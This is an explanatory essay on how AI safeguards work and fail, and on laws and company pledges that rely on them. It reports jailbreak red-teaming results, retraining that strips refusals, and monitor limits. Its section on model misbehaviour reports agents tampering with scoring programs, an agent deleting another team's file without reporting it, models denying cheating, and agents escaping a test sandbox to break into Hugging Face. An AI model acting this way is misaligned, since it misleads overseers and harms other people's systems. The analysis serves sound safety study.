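A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on computers they control, and customers send requests, or prompts, to those computers. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A model released this way has open weights. Some safeguards stop working once a model's weights are released.

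Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use separate classifiers to screen its conversations, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or add controls outside the model that can limit or halt it. These safeguards differ in who can switch them off and in whether they fail safe, as a scatterable mine does when its battery runs out.

### Trained refusal

A newly trained model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon if it has learned enough to write them. To make it refuse, the developer trains it further on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's weights, so customers have no switch to turn the refusals off. The developer can still produce a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI has done for outside testers.

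Trained refusal does not fail safe, because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold and answers any request that doesn't trigger a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that this kind of training rarely changes a model's capabilities and typically only adds a "wrapper" around them.

Refusals can also disappear unintentionally from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent example. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's model in the weeks before its release on 17 November 2026. The model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, so it had capabilities for the safeguards to restrict.

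One test consisted of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some of the other cases, it substituted a harmless sequence and helped with that, but SecureBio warned that the same help could work for harmful sequences. A week after hearing of the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request.

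Customers would not have noticed that the layer behind the classifiers had failed almost completely, because the full product, with its classifiers on, refused every request throughout. If someone had then found a way past the classifiers, or OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer, little would have stopped the model from helping.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be dangerous. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts off the answer, even partway through. Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block.

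The company that runs the model can switch its classifiers off. It can also make them fail safe, so that a crash blocks all answers until they are running again. But classifiers more often fail by mistaking a dangerous answer for a harmless one and letting it through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested its first system by inviting outsiders to break it. The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. They had ten target questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous, and a language model graded how much detail they obtained. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

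*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The system also checked prompts and answers separately, so an attack could succeed if each looked harmless alone. Anthropic's later systems read each answer together with its prompt.

The latest system reduces computation by screening in two stages. First, a simple formula called a probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, using 3.5% as much computation as the older design.

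The table shows how four systems performed when people tried to break them. A serious break is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Answers read together with prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
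| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The trend is encouraging, but there are too few breaks to be sure of it. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The latest system's better result than the middle two could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the target questions and the rewards partway through the series.

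The paid participants were also not the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The one serious break in the latest system took 30 hours to find, which would put off most casual users but not a determined group.

Jailbreaks often make a model worse at its job, which is a drawback for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered hard science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They found the difference worrying because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

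### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Data filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning dangerous information, while refusal training and classifiers are meant to stop it from revealing what it has learned. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of technical terms to flag documents in the training data, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

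Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On subjects unrelated to biology, they did as well as the unfiltered models.

More importantly, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still did poorly on the test. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, and one failed quickly even when the new text was unrelated to biology.

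Training data is filtered before the model is trained, so the finished model doesn't depend on a filter that could crash or be switched off. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds with a search tool or that a user puts in the prompt. None of the defences in the study held up when the model was both retrained and given dangerous documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the documents could read them without the model's help. This is less reassuring if the model understands the documents much better than the user does.

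They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The fairly harmless material used in such tests cost its creators more than $200,000 to assemble, and dangerous material may be harder to obtain.

The largest uncertainty is whether filtering works on the best models. The models in the study were weak even for their size, and the tests measured recall of facts. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the general science that the filter leaves in. Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers, although a company that keeps its weights private could give approved users a database of what the filter removed.

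### Systems that halt a model

Controls outside the model do not depend on what it knows or how it behaves in conversation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out layers of safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, models train without an internet connection, and monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

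OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does the halting. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model that OpenAI is training or testing.
2. If it finds a problem, it alerts someone or, in more serious cases, sends the job's identification number to Control Room to stop it.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the computers check whether it still has permission.
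4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the computers refuse.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the computers store each permission for a short time before checking again. OpenAI wants to make it instant. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

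The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and measures only how quickly a job stops after the decision to stop it. It excludes the time taken to notice a problem, which could be much longer. Monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. Stopping a model's output does not undo what it has already done or stop copies running on other people's computers.

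### Limits built into chips

The largest models need thousands of specialised chips, so a limit built into the chips could apply to any model that runs on them. In one proposed design, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a coded message that nobody can forge without the issuer's secret key. The licence expires after a set time or amount of work. If the issuer does not renew it, the chip slows down or stops, so the design fails safe.

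Another design checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, provided nobody has copied its secret key. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed software in 2025 that estimates location from such delays, but its customers choose whether to install it.

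Controls built into chips limit who can use large amounts of computing power and where they can use it. They are much less suited to limiting what people use it for, because a chip only does arithmetic, and the calculations for a vaccine look much like those for a pathogen. Owners also have physical possession of their chips and can try to disable the controls in private. Older chips without the controls would remain in use for years.

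There appear to be no public tests of chip limits comparable to those of classifiers. In a small but discouraging precedent, Nvidia sold a graphics card in 2021 that limited how fast buyers could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks accidentally released software that removed the limit. Nvidia has since argued against putting remote kill switches in chips because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The company has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but its objection is serious because anyone who stole the issuer's key might be able to shut down many data centres at once or remove the limits from every chip.

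### What open weights do to each safeguard

The table compares the safeguards and shows which of them still work after a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who can switch it off | Does it fail safe? | Does it survive open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model's answers | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model | No | No, retraining removes it easily |
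| Classifiers | Prompts and answers | The company running the model | Only for crashes, if the company designs them that way | No, users can run the model without them |
| Data filtering | What the model knows | Nobody quickly, but retraining may restore the knowledge | Mostly | Partly |
| Halt system | Jobs on the company's computers | The company | OpenAI's does, by its own account | No |
| Chip limits | Computing power | Whoever holds the keys, and perhaps an owner who tampers | Can do, if designed that way | Yes, but only on chips that have them |

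A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so they can keep using the old copy even if the developer fixes a flaw. A company that runs a model itself can correct a flaw for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

One response is to assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how much harm the model could then do. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both subjects. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

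This is a better test than counting refusals in a model that anyone can retrain. Still, outsiders may later find better ways to retrain the model than OpenAI did, and the company cannot withdraw it once they do. The approach also works only for models that are fairly weak without safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model would be very unlikely to pass a test that ignores its safeguards.

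### Random failures and deliberate ones

Suppose a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it holds through 10,000 attempts is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Over 100,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure rises above 99.99%.

That calculation is reasonable for mines, which mostly fail by accident. It can be badly wrong for AI safeguards because people learn from their attempts to get past them. Two safeguards could have identical test results, each failing on one in 10,000 prompts, even though one fails at random and the other always fails on one rare kind of prompt. A prompt that gets past the random safeguard once will probably not work again, so 1,000 attempts would produce 0.1 dangerous answers on average. Someone who discovers the kind of prompt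 that defeats the other safeguard could use it 1,000 times and get 1,000 dangerous answers.

Real safeguards seem to have both kinds of failure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes results from public competitions to break AI models. In one of them, apparently held that November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, with an average of 133 breaks each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made only 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

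Many of the others may have given up after a few attempts, and some models were much easier to break than others. But the people who succeeded probably also had more skill and reused methods that worked. An average failure rate doesn't show this difference, which matters because the most capable attackers are the ones to worry about.

One person may spend 30 hours finding an attack that works, but everyone who reads about it can then use it in minutes, perhaps on a different company's model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks in Gray Swan's competitions also worked on other models.

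Layers of safeguards have the same problem. As with the timer and battery in a mine, multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and an attack that defeats one layer may well defeat the next. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed with their classifier's less often than the scores of two ordinary classifiers agreed with each other. The probe was therefore more likely than a second classifier to catch what the first missed, and the combination worked better than a pair of classifiers.

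Repeated attacks help defenders too, at least when a company runs the model itself. The company can study an attack that many people are using, retrain its classifiers to recognise it and close the attackers' accounts. A published failure rate therefore applies only to the time of the test, because attackers and defenders both keep adapting.

The rates are also hard to compare because testers count different things. In Gray Swan's November competition, the safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, failed in 0.3% of attempts, or 3,000 per million. That is about 600 times the rate for Anthropic's latest classifiers, but Anthropic counted only attacks that worked on most of its target questions, so the difference is weak evidence of which company's safeguards are better.

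### When the model itself misbehaves

These safeguards mainly address misuse by people, but a model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent may cheat on a routine task, and refusal training and most misuse classifiers won't catch this because the request itself is harmless.

Gray Swan measures this separately as "reward hacking". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent might cheat by tampering with the program that scores its work or by crossing a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

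The share of runs in which agents cheated varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but small ones may not be, since a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Several open-weight models were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but the two worst were both closed, so keeping the weights private does not in itself make a model honest.

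*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. This result is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because a model counts as having cheated if it cheats even once.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents got past controls meant to isolate them, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that the isolation was inadequate. Because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, it is poor evidence of how a fully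 protected model would behave.

Data filtering is unlikely to stop models from cheating. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, and cheating looks more like a tendency. The remaining options are better training and outside controls such as isolation and halt systems. These controls can work whether a person or the model causes the problem.

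A model's own failures are not independent either, because every copy has the same weights. If one copy tends to cheat in a certain situation, the others probably will too. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 tasks that offered as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios.

Results for one model are also a poor guide to the next. Of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Engineers in older industries can build up evidence over decades on designs that change slowly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

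## How AI rules use safeguards and prohibitions

A European Union ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. General image generators are exempt if their developers have built in adequate safeguards. This exemption is the closest parallel in AI law to the one the United States sought for self-destructing mines.

Most other AI rules are milder. They require developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious failures, but let them decide what to build. Bans on whole capabilities have only been proposed. Most of these proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

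| Rule or proposal | Legal form | What triggers it | Who judges the safeguards | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older bans in the EU's AI Act | Prohibition | Selling or using AI for a listed practice | Nobody, since safeguards make no difference | Not applicable |
| New EU ban on sexual images | Prohibition with a technical exemption | Selling a system that can foreseeably make them | Regulators, once the system is on sale | The ban applies, with large fines |
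| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Prohibition | Training with more than a set amount of computation | Nobody, since safeguards make no difference | Not applicable |
| Companies' own frameworks | Conditional prohibition | A model reaches a capability threshold | The company | The company is supposed to hold the model back |
| OpenAI's proposed shared limits | Conditional prohibition | A model would pass an agreed limit | Not specified | Not specified |
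| California and New York laws | Duty to have and report safeguards | The developer's revenue and the model's size | The developer | The developer must report serious incidents |
| Illinois law | The same duty, with audits | Much the same | The developer, and outside auditors from 2028 | Much the same |

### Bans that ignore safeguards

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. A company may not, for example, sell software that infers employees' emotions at work, or build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet. Some bans have exceptions, which depend on who is using the system and why. An employer may monitor emotions for medical or safety reasons, but no safety feature makes it legal to do so for other reasons. The bans cover only uses of AI, and none forbids a model for being too capable.

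Campaigners want bans that go further. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This prohibition is conditional, but no developer could meet the conditions alone, however good its safeguards.

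The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a much more detailed plan in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. A lower limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips to check that members complied. People could keep using today's models.

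Nobody would have to judge whether a safeguard worked, because no safeguard would allow a company to exceed the limit on computation. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though such research is much harder to define than a computation limit. It acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

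### The EU's exemption for adequate safeguards

The new EU ban followed a scandal over Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Users had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The changes to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 included no such ban. National governments and the European Parliament each added one during the negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

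The European Parliament's position included an exemption from early on. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said the ban would not apply to systems with effective safety measures. Negotiators kept an exemption to spare general-purpose models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

The final text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It forbids a company to sell or launch a system on either of two grounds:

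- The system's intended purpose is to make the banned images.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The first ground covers "nudifier" apps, which are designed to undress people in photographs. Adding a filter does not make such an app legal, but an app that makes intimate images of adults can be legal if it reliably establishes their consent. The second ground covers general image generators such as Grok, whose legality depends on their safeguards. The same two grounds apply to child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

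A second ground avoids the loophole that campaigners saw in the word "primarily" in the 1996 mine rules. A company gains little by marketing a nudifier as a photo editor, because regulators can still consider what the product foreseeably does.

The law's preamble lists safeguards that could qualify, including refusal training, cleaner training data, content filters and systems that detect abuse. They must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of a banned image. Article 5 is stricter because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such images. Regulators could take the stricter view, since the article is binding and the preamble only guides its interpretation.

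Neither passage gives a number. If a million people tried to make such an image and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would succeed, and it is unclear whether that would be legally adequate. The 1996 mine rules had the opposite weakness, since they set exact failure rates but gave nobody the power to inspect.

The EU's exemption also requires more of safeguards than the American proposal for mines did, because an image generator's safeguards have to protect people from the day it goes on sale. The exemption had some support outside the industry. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone jailbreaks their system.

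But nobody has to approve the safeguards before a system goes on sale, so regulators might judge them only after people have been harmed, as with Grok.

The exemption is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Running one without its filters arguably involves no modification, and retraining it to remove refusals may or may not count as a "significant" modification. Developers must correct misuse that they observe, but the preamble requires only corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. This is realistic, but developers of the least controllable systems may therefore have the lightest duty.

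*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter it. The ban mostly does not cover private individuals, because the AI Act does not regulate personal, non-professional use, but criminal law may apply to them.

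In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. This may matter less for the largest systems, since the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system when one company made both the system and its underlying model. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and that European companies can still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, bans exports too.

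### Company promises to wait for safeguards

Several AI companies have written conditional prohibitions for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have them during development.

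OpenAI's own staff assess the evidence and its leaders decide. Reaching a threshold means the company must do more work, but does not necessarily prevent it from releasing the model. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Companies can adopt or abandon such conditional prohibitions without any change in the law.

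On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

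### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives keeping people in control as the reason both for building AI and for limiting it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient.

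OpenAI's proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. OpenAI did suggest a measure, perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, then

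perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, which is the negative average of ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word. Researchers use the two measures interchangeably.

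In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

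The first drawback is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage. The table shows the examples from the exchange that appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
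| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, with almost no downside. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

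OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until late 2025. It would probably slow the company more today, because its pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

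Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the best closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That could still be valuable, because it would give researchers about twice as long to improve their monitoring before models reached a given level of capability.

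Mowshowitz points out that scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into different units and train on different data. Measuring loss per character on the same text would solve part of this problem, but somebody would have to keep the text secret from every developer.

Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would make a limit harder to get around, but it would also give companies more grounds for dispute when a model passed on some measures and failed on others.

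### State laws that require safety plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

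New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

Neither law sets a standard that safeguards must meet. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework that the developer itself published, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

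California and New York both considered going further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition on release in 2025, but dropped it from the final law after negotiations with the governor.

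Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could reveal that a company is not following its own plan, but even a careful audit will not make the model safe if the plan is weak.

The EU has stronger powers over the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model if it finds a serious risk.

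### A forced withdrawal and a voluntary pause

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. It used export controls, which were written for another purpose and normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. If so, the framework is a conditional prohibition. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration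 was refusing to release information about it, so outsiders cannot tell what conditions a model must meet.

The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a commercial model quickly when the company runs it on its own computers. The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI voluntarily stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company decided when to stop and which changes were enough to resume. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

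The pause is some evidence that a leading developer will halt its work when a safeguard fails, even under commercial pressure. But it lasted only 11 days, and it is much less clear what a company would do if a fix took a year. The pause also followed an incident, whereas the company frameworks are supposed to make a developer stop before anything goes wrong, when a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready.

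### The case for safeguards

Safeguards can preserve the benefits of a dangerous capability. In its post, OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Cyber defence is the most persuasive example, because banning the capability would take it from defenders as well as attackers.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that people can keep the models they already have, but a ban would still delay or prevent treatments and discoveries that future models might have made. The size of this loss depends on which capability is banned. People would lose little if nudifier apps disappeared, and the EU banned them outright while exempting general image generators with good safeguards.

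Rules based on safeguards can also keep up with the technology. The EU requires "state-of-the-art" measures, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be adequate in 2028, even if lawmakers don't amend the law. The 1907 rules on sea mines, by contrast, never caught up with magnetic mines. But flexible rules can also loosen, especially when the people who must follow them also write them, as when Anthropic retreated from its 2023 promise and the Pentagon abandoned its limit on cluster munition duds.

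Opponents of bans also worry that rivals will ignore them. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A country that observed a ban while others carried on could lose its lead without making anyone safer.

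This is a good argument against acting alone, but it applies to safeguards too. Testing and monitoring take time and money, and a company that skips them gains an advantage, which is why OpenAI now wants shared limits. Those limits would need a way to detect cheating, as MIRI's treaty would. But a developer may accept a temporary limit more readily than a ban with no obvious end.

### The case for bans

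A ban can be clearer than a requirement for safeguards. An inspector who knows how much computation a company used can tell whether it exceeded MIRI's limit without judging whether its safeguards were "adequate". A clear limit also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that one more model is safe enough.

It is hard to find a number that corresponds to danger. Computation and perplexity are easier to measure than safety, but the o3 example shows that a more capable model can pass a test that a weaker one fails. It is easier to clearly define a use, such as making sexual images of an identifiable person, than a level of intelligence. Even so, the EU's ban needed a long explanation of which images it covers.

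Bans also make people less dependent on developers' own tests. A developer knows its model best, but it has a strong financial reason to conclude that its safeguards work, and outsiders often see only the results it chooses to publish. If the capability itself were banned, the developer could not use a mistaken or dishonest test of those safeguards to justify putting the model on the market.

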